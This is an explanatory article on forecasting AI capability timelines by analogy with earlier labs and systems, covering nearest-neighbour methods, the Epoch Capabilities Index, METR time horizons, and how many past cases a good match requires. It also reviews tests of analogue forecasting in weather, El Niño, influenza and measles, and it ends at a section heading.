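# Forecasting AI capability timelines from comparable earlier systems and labs

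## How forecasting from similar past cases works

Analogue forecasting means predicting what will happen in one case from what happened in similar cases. A forecaster describes the present situation, searches a record of earlier situations for the most similar ones, and takes what followed them as the forecast. The method comes from weather forecasting, and statisticians often call it nearest-neighbour prediction. Epidemiologists, project planners and sales analysts also use versions of it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the case might be a company whose models have improved at a certain pace over the past year, and the record might contain the histories of other companies. The forecast might be the size of the next improvement, or the date when a model first manages a given task.

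People forecast from similar past cases before the method was formalised. *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) recounts that until the First World War, weather forecasters worked largely from memory of past patterns of warm and cold air. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later turned the practice into a formal procedure. Both versions depend on a principle that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell stated in the nineteenth century, that "from like antecedents follow like consequents". Maxwell argued that a useful rule has to be this loose because exactly the same circumstances never recur. Most of the forecaster's work is therefore deciding which past cases are similar enough to use.

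### The steps

The forecaster first describes the target, the case to be forecast, using a few numbers called features. For an AI lab, these could be its recent gains on a capability index, its current score, or the computing power available to it. The choice of features matters because the method treats two cases with the same features as identical, however much they differ in other ways.

The next step is to assemble a library, the collection of past cases to search. Each case needs the same features as the target and a known successor, meaning whatever happened next. An analogue is a past case similar enough to the target for its successor to serve as a forecast. Some libraries consist of separate histories, one per lab or per epidemic. Others are a single long record, such as decades of daily weather, in which every day but the last can be a case. In such a weather record, the day most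 like today is usually yesterday, because weather persists, and yesterday adds little independent evidence. In the textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026) therefore require a minimum gap in time between the target and any analogue. AI forecasts need similar care, since two versions of one model that came out a month apart are hardly two independent cases.

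Forecasters also need to align cases from different years, which means putting them on a common timeline and a common scale. Calendar dates are a poor basis for comparing labs, because a lab that began work in 2015 and one that began in 2023 were at different stages in any given month. Counting the months since each lab first passed the same score lets forecasters compare them at the same stage.

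The forecaster then needs a similarity measure, a rule that turns the differences between two cases into one distance. Ordinary straight-line distance is a common choice. For two cases with features (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) it is

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²].

Features in different units need rescaling first. Otherwise a difference of a thousand employees would swamp a difference of four or five index points.

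After calculating the distances, the forecaster finds the k cases closest to the target, called its k nearest neighbours, and averages their successors. If k is 1, the forecast is the closest case's successor. Averaging over several neighbours makes the forecast less sensitive to noise, as Tan and colleagues note. But where the library is sparse, some of those neighbours may be quite far from the target, and a rule such as "take the nearest two" produces a forecast even when the matches are poor. One remedy is to accept only the cases within a chosen distance, which is also how Cecconi and colleagues define an analogue. A search with this cut-off sometimes finds no cases, and how often that happens depends on the size of the library and the number of features that have to agree.

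The spread of later outcomes among the similar past cases also gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The forecaster has some reason for confidence if the outcomes were all much alike. If they varied widely, the forecast should include their range as well as their average.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the target lab gained 4 points on a capability index two quarters ago and 5 points last quarter. The forecaster wants to predict its gain next quarter using the histories of four earlier labs. All the histories are already aligned.

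| Lab | Gains in two successive quarters | Distance from the target (4, 5) | Gain in the following quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6 | √(0² + 1²) = 1.0 | 7 |
| B | 5, 5 | √(1² + 0²) = 1.0 | 6 |
| C | 1, 2 | √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 | 2 |
| D | 9, 8 | √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 | 5 |

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours are Labs A and B. Their successor values are 7 and 6, so the analogue forecast is the average, 6.5. The one-point gap between them probably understates the uncertainty, since two cases are too few to estimate how often a lab with this kind of start later stalls.

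Small choices change the forecast. With k = 3, Lab C joins the neighbours and the forecast drops to 5.0. Changing the similarity measure can distort the forecast more. If the forecaster compared only how much the gain grew from one quarter to the next, Lab C would match the target perfectly, because both gains grew by one point. The forecast would then be 2, even though Lab C was improving at a third of the target's pace.

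Weighting the cases by distance makes the forecast depend less on the choice of k. Tan and colleagues suggest the weight e^(−S·d/d̄), where d is a case's distance from the target, d̄ is the average distance and S is a number the forecaster sets. With all four labs included, the forecast is 5.0 at S = 0, where every lab counts equally, about 5.8 at S = 1 and about 6.4 at S = 3. As S grows further, the forecast approaches 6.5, the figure for Labs A and B.

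### Reference classes, trends and causal models

The forecast of 6.5 assumes that the reasons Labs A and B went on to gain 7 and 6 also apply to the target, though it doesn't require knowing what those reasons were. The features have to capture them at least indirectly, and similar starts still have to lead to similar later progress. This second condition is less certain if the pace of AI progress has changed, as the research group Epoch AI reports it did around 2024.

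Even a close match is useful only for so long. The analogue starts at some small distance δ₀ from the target, and the two then drift apart. In chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, Cecconi and colleagues explain, a small gap grows exponentially at a rate λ, so the forecast stays within a tolerance Δ for a time of about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, halving the initial gap extends the forecast by (ln 2)/λ, however good the match already was. In systems without chaos, the gap grows more slowly and forecasts usually last longer. AI labs may not follow either pattern, but a forecast one quarter ahead from a neighbour's record deserves more trust than one eight quarters ahead.

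Weighting all four labs equally gives 5.0, which is a reference class forecast. A reference class is a set of past cases whose whole spread of outcomes the forecaster uses, without singling out the closest. Here the class is "earlier labs", and the successors average 5.0 and range from 2 to 7. Once the forecaster has decided that the target belongs to the class, its own gains of 4 and 5 are not used. The forecaster assumes that the target is a typical member and that whatever distinguishes Lab A from Lab D does little to predict what comes next. This is the cautious choice when there are few cases or the features are doubtful, but it discards good information if the features do predict the outcome. Forecasters can also disagree about which labs belong in the class. Someone who thought Lab C too slow to belong would leave it out and forecast 6.0.

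Trend extrapolation needs no other labs at all. The target has gained 4.5 points a quarter on average, so it will gain 4.5 next quarter. Tan and colleagues describe a general family of such rules, autoregressive models, in which the next value is a weighted sum of the same series' earlier values plus a random error. With two earlier values the forecast is

next gain = φ₁ × (last gain) + φ₂ × (gain before that).

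Weights of ½ and ½ give the average, 4.5. Weights of 2 and −1 continue the rise from 4 to 5 and give 6. Two data points are too few to show which trend is right. Whichever weights the forecaster picks, they assume that the forces behind the lab's past gains will keep working in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, and they extend that trend three years, to October 2028, for a rise of 1.65 units. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

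A causal model forecasts an outcome from the factors that drive it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of numerical weather prediction, argued that forecasters should solve the physical equations of the atmosphere instead of searching for past patterns, and Cecconi and colleagues observe that he turned out to be right about weather. A causal model of a lab would relate its gains to inputs such as computing power, data and research staff. Suppose, in the invented example, that gains are proportional to computing power and that the target lab has just doubled its computing power. The causal forecast is then 10, twice last quarter's gain of 5. An average of the library's successors cannot exceed the largest of them, which is 7, and a line fitted to the lab's own past gains does not account for the added computing power.

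That reach is useful only if someone knows the mechanism and can quantify it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model includes a parameter for how far growth in AI capability will outpace a steady exponential. Little data exists to estimate this parameter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

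### Measuring AI capability

Forecasts about real labs need a real scale in place of the invented index. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) works poorly because models soon get nearly everything right, and the benchmark then cannot show which model is better. Ho and colleagues addressed this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI keeps up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

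The ECI borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. Release dates and computing power do not enter, so any rise in the index over time comes from the scores and is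 not built into the method.

Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A library of past cases built from ECI scores may need updating, because Epoch AI refits the whole data set as results come in, and a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A single score also doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker, so two labs with equal scores may be less alike than the index suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

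METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, describes how it is measured. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and for most tasks METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours.

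METR's horizon estimates are imprecise. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates also mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In May 2026 METR began to warn that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

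Time horizons grow by doubling, so a forecaster should normally take their logarithms before comparing them. A move from one hour to two then counts as much as a move from ten hours to twenty. Taking logarithms also makes changes in time horizon roughly comparable to changes in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

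On either scale, the frontier is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. If four successive models score 140, 138, 146 and 145, the frontier is 140, 140, 146 and 146. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) draws its trend lines using only models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model. The frontier can never fall, and it can pass from one lab to another, so it may look much steadier than any single lab's record. Past records of individual labs are therefore doubtful analogues for the frontier, and vice versa. The frontier also depends on which models have been tested, and METR cautions that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable ones.

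Models also differ in who can run them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run or modify the model on their own machines. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. A closed model, such as GPT-5, is available only through its developer's service, and the developer can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense, because its developer may keep the training data and code private.

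### What counts as a capability timeline

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the word for the expected wait until various transformational milestones, and complains that people arguing about timelines often mean different ones. A timeline has to name the scale, the threshold and the models that count before anyone can check it, which a prediction that AI will soon work like a colleague fails to do. METR's 2025 extrapolation, which had AI reaching a time horizon of 167 working hours, or one month of work, in 2030, meets that standard.

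A forecaster can use past cases to estimate a timeline by forecasting gains and adding them up until they reach the threshold. Suppose the milestone in the invented example is 13 points above the target's present score. The lab would reach it in two quarters at the analogue forecast of 6.5 points a quarter, in 2.6 quarters at the reference class rate of 5.0, and in 2.9 quarters at its own average of 4.5. These estimates assume that each rate stays constant. A more careful forecaster would use later quarters from the records of Labs A and B, or treat the first forecast as an actual result and search the library again for cases close to (5, 6.5), though repeating the search could compound any error.

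The successor can also be a length of time, such as the number of months each earlier lab took to get from one score to a higher one. The forecast is then a date directly. Some labs won't have reached the higher score yet, so their total time is unknown, but a forecaster who leaves them out will tend to expect the milestone too soon.

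## How many past cases a good match requires

In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of weather maps for pairs that looked alike, to measure how quickly two similar states of the atmosphere drift apart. He had about 3,650 maps, two for each day, and each gave the heights of three pressure surfaces at roughly 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as quoted in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021). The lack of good matches also spoiled the measurement, because Lorenz expected mediocre pairs to drift apart more slowly than good ones.

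In 1994 Huug van den Dool, a forecaster at the US weather agency NOAA, estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data to find two weather maps of the whole hemisphere that agree to within observational error. The Earth is less than 10¹⁰ years old. He concluded that with the 10 to 100 years of data available, close matches were likely only over small areas or on two or three features at once.

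The estimate is so large because each additional feature on which two cases must match multiplies the length of the search, whether the cases are weather maps or AI labs.

### Recurrence and Kac's lemma

The theory starts from a theorem Henri Poincaré published in 1890. A system that moves under fixed laws within a limited range of states will almost always return arbitrarily close to a state it has been in before, and will do so infinitely often. Cecconi and colleagues explain that the theorem, usually stated for systems without friction, also holds for systems with friction once they have settled into their long-run behaviour. A forecaster with a long enough record is therefore sure to find an analogue, but the theorem doesn't specify how long the record must be.

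Under Kac's lemma, which the mathematician Mark Kac proved in 1947, the mean time between a system's visits to a set of states is one divided by the share of time it spends there. If one day in 100 is similar enough to today to count as an analogue, analogues occur every 100 days on average.

Suppose a match requires two days to agree on several independent features, each to within about a tenth of its range. One feature agrees on roughly one day in 10, two features on one day in 100, and d features on one day in 10^d. The average wait is 1,000 days for three features. For ten it is 10 billion days, or 27 million years. More generally, if each feature has to agree to within a fraction ε of its range, the number of cases required grows as

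(1/ε)^d.

This is only an average. By van den Dool's reasoning, a 95% chance of at least one match requires about three times as many cases. According to Platzer and colleagues, Catherine Nicolis showed in 1998 that waiting times for a match vary widely around their mean and that some states need a much larger library than others. States that the system seldom visits are the hardest to match, and a lab at the frontier of AI is unusual almost by definition.

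The exponent d is the effective dimension, the number of independent features on which two cases must agree to count as similar. It can be far smaller than the number of features in the data, because features that always move together count as one. *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) describes it for weather maps as the number of independently varying spatial patterns.

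Cecconi and colleagues show how much the effective dimension matters using Lorenz's toy model of the atmosphere, in which variables arranged in a ring influence their neighbours. The effective dimension was 3.1 with 21 variables and 6.6 with 20. More variables usually mean a higher dimension, but they chose settings that reversed this to show that counting variables is not enough. In the 21-variable version, 100 past states were enough to find a match no farther away than 1% of the largest possible distance, while 10 million were too few in the 20-variable version. The expression (1/ε)^d describes only how fast the required number of past states grows, and the actual number differs from system to system.

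Both versions are chaotic, so chaos can't explain why only one of them has usable analogues. Good matches can also be rare in a system without chaos. Cecconi and colleagues consider a chain of oscillators with unrelated frequencies. Its motion is regular, but the time it takes to return to the same configuration grows exponentially with the number of oscillators. They therefore conclude that effective dimension limits the method more than chaos does.

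Chaos matters once the forecaster has found an analogue, because it shortens the time for which the forecast stays usable,

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

by raising λ, the rate at which errors grow. But if the initial gap δ₀ is larger than the tolerance Δ even for the best analogue, the logarithm is negative and the forecast is useless from the outset, whatever the value of λ.

Adding cases to the library lengthens the forecast slowly. The distance to the nearest case shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the number of cases and d is the dimension. By the formula for T, ten times as many cases lengthen the forecast by (ln 10)/(λd), which is 0.74/λ when d is 3.1 and 0.35/λ when d is 6.6.

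### How close the nearest cases are

Forecasters usually average several neighbours and can only use the library they have, so Platzer and colleagues worked out how far away the k nearest cases will be in a library of a given size.

Suppose distance is scaled so that a share r^d of all cases lies within a distance r of the target. Within a distance of 0.1, that is 10% of cases if d is 1, 1% if d is 2, and 0.001% if d is 5. A library of L cases then has about L × r^d of them within r. Setting this number equal to k and solving for r gives the typical distance of the k-th nearest case:

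r_k ≈ (k/L)^(1/d).

The table applies the formula to the third-nearest case.

| Effective dimension d | Distance of the third-nearest case in a library of 30 | Library needed to bring that distance down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 300,000 |

On this scale a distance of 1 covers the whole library, so with five independent features the third-nearest of 30 labs is hardly close. The formula assumes a large library and a k far below L. Three out of 30 barely meets that condition, and the figures for small libraries are illustrative. For real data, the formula also needs a constant multiplier. In the wind data that Platzer and colleagues studied, this constant was typically between 0.4 and 0.7 when they measured distances relative to the typical distance between two random states.

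An unusually close match is also less likely when the forecaster compares cases on more features. With d features, the distance of the k-th neighbour varies around its mean by a fraction of about 1/(d√k). For the third neighbour this is 58% with one feature but 12% with five, so a forecaster using five features can be fairly sure of getting a mediocre match. The neighbours also become hard to tell apart. The tenth-nearest case is about ten times as far away as the nearest with one feature, but only 1.6 times as far with five. As more features are added, the nearest and farthest cases in the library end up at almost the same distance, so ranking them by similarity means very little.

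The wind data covered five years of hourly readings at 8,190 points off the coast of Brittany, and their effective dimension averaged about 16. Because the wind changes little from one hour to the next, the roughly 40,000 hourly maps amounted to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent cases. Even with this sparse library, the formula predicted the average distances satisfactorily, though it overstated how much they varied. Platzer and colleagues also made forecasts in Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, at dimensions of about 8 and 12. The higher dimension required a library 100 times larger to keep the matches equally dense and the forecast errors similar in size.

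Rearranging the formula shows how many independent features a library can support:

d ≤ ln(L/k) / ln(1/r).

A forecaster with 30 labs who wants three neighbours within a distance of 0.3 can use at most 1.9 dimensions, or about two features. With 300 labs, which is more than anyone is likely to have, the limit is 3.8. The limit falls as the forecaster asks for more neighbours. Platzer and colleagues give the example of a library of 10,000 cases that can supply one sufficiently close match in ten dimensions. The same library can supply 25 equally close matches only in about six dimensions.

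### What the remedies give up

Most forecasters respond by matching on fewer features. Meteorologists, for example, reduce a map to a handful of its main patterns of variation and compare only those. The neighbours become closer because the comparison ignores some of the differences. Platzer and colleagues caution that their formula does not measure how much information is lost, and that the dimension a library can support may be too low to represent how the system behaves. In that case, the forecaster has to find more cases, which is seldom possible, or accept worse matches. A search that compares AI labs only on their last two gains cannot distinguish a lab that has just doubled its computing power from one that is running out of money. Less information is lost when features overlap. AI benchmark scores overlap so much that a single capability factor accounts for much of their variation.

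Forecasters can also find closer matches by narrowing the region they compare. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, close analogues are unlikely unless the search covers one variable within a radius of 1,000 kilometres or less, or otherwise involves no more than three degrees of freedom. But a match on local conditions leaves out weather approaching from outside the region, and the forecast gets worse once that weather arrives. Comparing labs on coding ability alone has the same weakness, because a new training method that first succeeds in mathematics may reach coding models a few months later.

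Coarser matching works well when the forecaster cares mainly about slow, large-scale changes. Tides are a good example. People were compiling usable tide tables from past records in the first half of the nineteenth century, and even now computers can't forecast tides directly from the fundamental equations. A full description of the sea would include every small eddy, but Cecconi and colleagues report that studies of tidal records found effective dimensions of only three to four. They reproduced the effect in a model with a few slow variables and many small, fast ones. Its effective dimension was about 10 for very close matches and about 3 for rough ones, so a mediocre analogue of the whole system could still be a good analogue of its slow part.

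The atmosphere has some slow features of this kind. Ghil and Robertson (2002) write in *"Waves" vs. "particles" in the atmosphere's phase space* that details of the flow disappear after about ten days, while certain gross features recur after 10 to 50 days. A forecaster who matches on such features has to give up the detail. For AI, this might mean forecasting a year's progress on a capability index without trying to predict the month a particular model will come out.

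Van den Dool proposed building a match when the record does not contain one. A constructed analogue is a weighted sum of past cases, with the weights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the target. The forecaster then applies the same weights to what followed each past case. In *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST*, van den Dool used the method to forecast sea surface temperature, matching the five leading patterns of global sea surface temperature in each of four successive three-month periods, or 20 numbers in total. A natural analogue is hard to find even in easier searches. A comment on NOAA's climate.gov, *RE: Odd critique of statistical tools*, describes a simple search, using only the previous year's sea surface temperatures, that found just six even minimally similar cases in about 60 years of records.

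The invented example of the four labs shows how the construction works. The target gained 4 points and then 5. Half of Lab A's record (4, 6) plus 0.4 of Lab B's (5, 5) comes to exactly (4, 5). Lab A went on to gain 7 and Lab B 6, so the forecast is

0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.9.

However, perfect matches of this sort are easy to find. Adding 1.3 times Lab C's record (1, 2) to 0.3 times Lab D's (9, 8) also gives (4, 5), although neither lab resembles the target. This combination gives a forecast of 4.1.

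One way to get a single answer is to use all four labs and minimize the sum of the squared weights. Labs A to D then get weights of about 0.46, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.13, and the forecast is 5.2. A linear regression of the successors on the two earlier gains, without a constant term, gives the same forecast. Tippett and DelSole proved in *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* (2013) that the standard versions of the method always produce the same forecasts as linear regression. When there are many features, they are also just as prone to overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the past data.

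A constructed analogue is therefore much less persuasive than a real past case that resembled the target and had a known outcome. It also assumes that effects add up in proportion, so that combining half of one lab's history with two-fifths of another's would produce half of the first lab's outcome plus two-fifths of the second's. Natural analogues, by contrast, allow for effects that don't add up, according to the climate.gov comment, but a forecast based on a handful of them depends heavily on which cases happen to be in the record.

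### Series that never return

All of these results assume a system that returns to its earlier states. Poincaré's theorem requires a limited range of states, and Kac's lemma requires fixed long-run frequencies. Platzer and colleagues also assume fixed frequencies, and note that this assumption fails when climate change shifts them. Seasonal changes are also a problem, so meteorologists usually search for matches only around the target's calendar date.

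A steadily improving technology violates the assumption much more severely. The AI frontier never falls, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it rises by 0.55 units a year, so earlier frontier scores within 0.1 units of today's go back only about two months. A careful forecaster excludes those recent scores as near-duplicates, and starting the record ten years earlier wouldn't add a single match. In terms of Kac's lemma, the share of time the series has spent near any given level shrinks towards zero as the series moves on, so the average wait for a return grows without limit.

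Comparing gains instead of scores can help, because a series that climbs steadily never returns to an earlier score but may gain five points in a quarter many times. This works only if the pace itself has no trend. If the pace of AI progress changed around 2024, as Epoch AI reports, gains as small as those of earlier years may not recur. A forecaster could also match on changes in the gains, but each such step discards information, which is why the much slower Lab C matched the target in the invented example.

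Matching on levels requires other labs' systems. A lab that reaches 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the first time has no earlier 140 in its own record, but a rival may have passed 140 a year before. Labs that trail the leader can therefore have analogues at their own level, but the leader has none. The forecaster has to match the leader on gains or on relative position, such as its lead in months over the second-placed lab. Leads can widen and narrow repeatedly while scores keep rising, so a similar lead may have occurred before. The forecaster can also look for leaders in other technologies, though these are less like the target in almost every other respect.

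The theorems do not cover these borrowed cases, because they describe a single system that follows one set of laws. For such a system, a longer record eventually contains a closer match, and a closer match gives a longer usable forecast. Neither is guaranteed when the cases come from different labs. Adding ten labs does not provide a closer match if all ten are unlike the target, and two labs with identical features may still develop differently because one has better data or more experienced staff. In the formula for T, the forecast can be made to last any length of time if δ₀ is small enough. But with a borrowed case, some of the error comes from differences between the two labs and would remain even if δ₀ were zero.

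The labs are also not independent of one another. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's researchers, so 30 histories may count as far fewer than 30 independent cases, as the hourly wind maps did. A chip shortage could slow nearly all of them in the same year. Climate scientists can partly solve this problem by simulating many copies of a changing climate and comparing them on the same date, but the development of AI has happened only once.

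The distance formula can still describe how thinly cases are spread, which requires only that the target and the library come from the same population. Forecasters can use it to see, for example, that 30 labs are too few for five independent features. But a lab that is ahead of all the others is at the edge of that population or beyond it, so its nearest neighbours are further away than the formula suggests, and they all lie on the same side. Averaging their successors tends to pull the forecast back towards what less advanced labs did. No theorem gives the size of that error, so forecasters have to measure it by making such forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

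## Tests of automatic matching in weather, epidemics, sales and sport

Researchers in several other fields have measured such errors. In their tests, a computer picked similar past cases by a fixed rule, and the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. Some of these forecasts were as good as the best alternatives, while others were little better than forecasts based on randomly chosen cases.

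### Weather at a single station

One of the most successful versions compares past forecasts instead of past weather. *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble* (Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues, 2013) starts from an ordinary weather model. Suppose the model predicts a wind of 8 metres per second at one weather station 24 hours from now. The computer searches the archive for the same model's past 24-hour forecasts for that station with similar values on a few selected features. The winds that the station measured on those occasions form the analogue ensemble. Their average is the best guess, and their spread shows how far off it might be. If the model tends to predict too much wind in such conditions, the measurements correct the error without anyone having to work out its cause.

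Delle Monache and colleagues tested the analogue ensemble on wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead, at 550 stations across the United States, between late April and July 2011. Its library held only 12 to 15 months of observations, along with forecasts from a Canadian weather model for the same period. They compared the method with two regression methods, one that corrected the same single forecast the analogue ensemble used and one that corrected 21 forecasts from a separate ensemble system. The analogue ensemble was at least as skilful as both, and it needed less computing in real time than the method based on 21 forecasts.

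Five years of data had been too few for Lorenz, who matched weather across a hemisphere, but one year was enough here because the match covered one place and a few features. The weather model had also done the hardest part, the forecast from today's weather, so the analogues were needed only to estimate the model's usual error. This works as long as the model stays the same, since an archive from before a major upgrade contains the errors of a different model.

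An AI forecaster could copy the procedure by extrapolating a lab's own trend, finding earlier cases where the same rule gave a similar forecast for other labs, and checking how far off those forecasts were.

### El Niño several months ahead

El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, is a much harder target. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), an article on NOAA's climate.gov, describes a search made in autumn 2014, when forecasters were unsure whether an El Niño would form. The library was the record of sea surface temperatures in the central Pacific from 1950 to 2013. The similarity measure was a weighted distance over the latest 13 months,

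d = √[w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + … + w₁₃(a₁₃ − b₁₃)²],

where a and b are the monthly temperatures in the two years. The five most recent months carried 60% of the weight, because recent temperatures had correlated best with later ones.

The six nearest years were followed by very different winters. Three had an El Niño and three did not, and January temperatures ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. That range was somewhat narrower than six randomly chosen years would have given, but wider than the best climate and statistical models gave. According to the article, forecasters had largely abandoned analogue systems over the previous two decades as newer methods proved more accurate.

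A two-year El Niño began in 1986, one of the six analogues, and was stronger in its second year. The article called it foolhardy to predict a repeat from so few cases. A weak El Niño formed in the winter of 2014–15, and one of the strongest on record followed a year later. The 1986 analogue turned out to be a good guide, but a forecaster in 2014 had no sound reason to prefer it to the other five.

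### Learning which features should count

Climate scientists have since got round the short record by searching simulations, which can supply thousands of years of plausible climate. In *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) built a library of almost 4,800 simulated years from 19 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. They first removed the warming trend so that a July from 1900 could match one from 2050. One task was to forecast summer temperatures in the American Midwest a month ahead.

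A neural network also learns from the data which parts of the map matter most. It multiplies two maps of surface temperature by the same grid of weights, measures the difference between the weighted maps, and uses this to predict how different the Midwest will be a month later in the two cases. Training adjusts the weights so that pairs of maps with small weighted differences have similar outcomes. The weights must average 1, so raising the weight of one region means lowering that of another. In this task, the network put most of the emphasis on the central United States, and some on the northern mid-latitudes and the seas around Indonesia.

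Forecasts with the learned weights beat those from matching the whole globe equally, matching only the Midwest, using the seasonal average, and assuming that current conditions would persist. The skill score was one minus the ratio of the method's error to that of the seasonal average. The learned weights raised this score by 17% on simulated data and by 51% on a reconstruction of real weather since 1940. These gains are relative to scores that can be small. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15, for instance, is a 50% gain in skill but reduces the error by less than 6%. Landsberg and colleagues call the improvement modest.

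The best results usually came from averaging about 50 analogues, more than most forecasters could find for an AI lab. Learning the weights takes even more data, because the network must be trained on many pairs of cases with known outcomes. Thirty labs form 435 pairs, but each lab appears in 29 of them, so they hold far less information than 435 independent pairs would. With so few labs, a forecaster could perhaps learn whether recent gains should count for more than computing power, but trying to learn anything more detailed would risk overfitting.

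### Epidemics

Influenza returns every winter, so each year adds a complete rise and fall to the records. *Prediction of the spread of influenza epidemics by the method of analogues* (Viboud et al., 2003) used 938 consecutive weeks of French surveillance data, from 1984 to 2002, for the whole country and each of its 21 regions. The method searched for past stretches of weeks that resembled the current one and used what followed them as the forecast. One week ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual regional incidence was 0.81 for the method of analogues and 0.73 for autoregressive models. Ten weeks ahead, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.09.

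The growing gap probably reflects how the two methods treat a turning point. Ten weeks is long enough for an influenza epidemic to peak and collapse. The analogues come from earlier epidemics that had already done so, so the weeks that followed them include the downturn. An autoregressive model applies the same weights to recent values whether an epidemic is starting or about to peak. Labs whose progress stalled could similarly help forecast a slowdown, if the library contains enough of them. France's surveillance network adopted the analogue method for short-term forecasts of influenza and acute diarrhoea, according to its website, Sentiweb.

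Predictability also depends on how regular the epidemics are. *Measles as a case study in nonlinear forecasting and chaos* found that measles before mass vaccination was relatively predictable in England and Wales, where epidemics mostly came every two years, and less so in New York City, where gaps of one, two and three years alternated. The pattern can also depend on the size of the area. Measles looked chaotic within single British cities, while the national total followed a noisy two-year cycle. Progress at the AI frontier, combined across many labs, may likewise follow a different pattern from progress at any one lab.

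Forecasting influenza from analogues depends on the assumption, stated in *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods*, that the current state determines what comes next. A vaccine or a new strain can break this assumption, because the same recent case counts then no longer lead to the same epidemic.

The similarity measure can also miss important differences. *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City* used an analogue forecast as a baseline for 42 neighbourhoods, averaging other seasons with weights proportional to their correlation with the current one. But correlation ignores scale, so a season with twice as many cases every week would count as a perfect match. The invented Lab C matched the target for a similar reason. The New York baseline also drew on all seven recorded outbreaks, whatever their order, so some forecasts used data from seasons that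 came later. A proper backtest gives a method only the data available at the time of the forecast and scores it on what happened afterwards.

Forecasters can measure how far ahead a forecast stays useful. In 1990 the ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May made nearest-neighbour forecasts of measles, chickenpox and marine plankton, and plotted their accuracy against the number of steps ahead. In a chaotic series, accuracy starts high and then drops because small differences between neighbours grow. In a regular cycle blurred by measurement error, accuracy stays about the same at every horizon. Accuracy dropped for measles in New York but not for chickenpox. Critics later pointed out that random shocks to a system also produce a drop, so the test cannot prove chaos, but forecasters can still use it to decide how many steps ahead such forecasts are worth making.

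### Borrowing from other species, products and players

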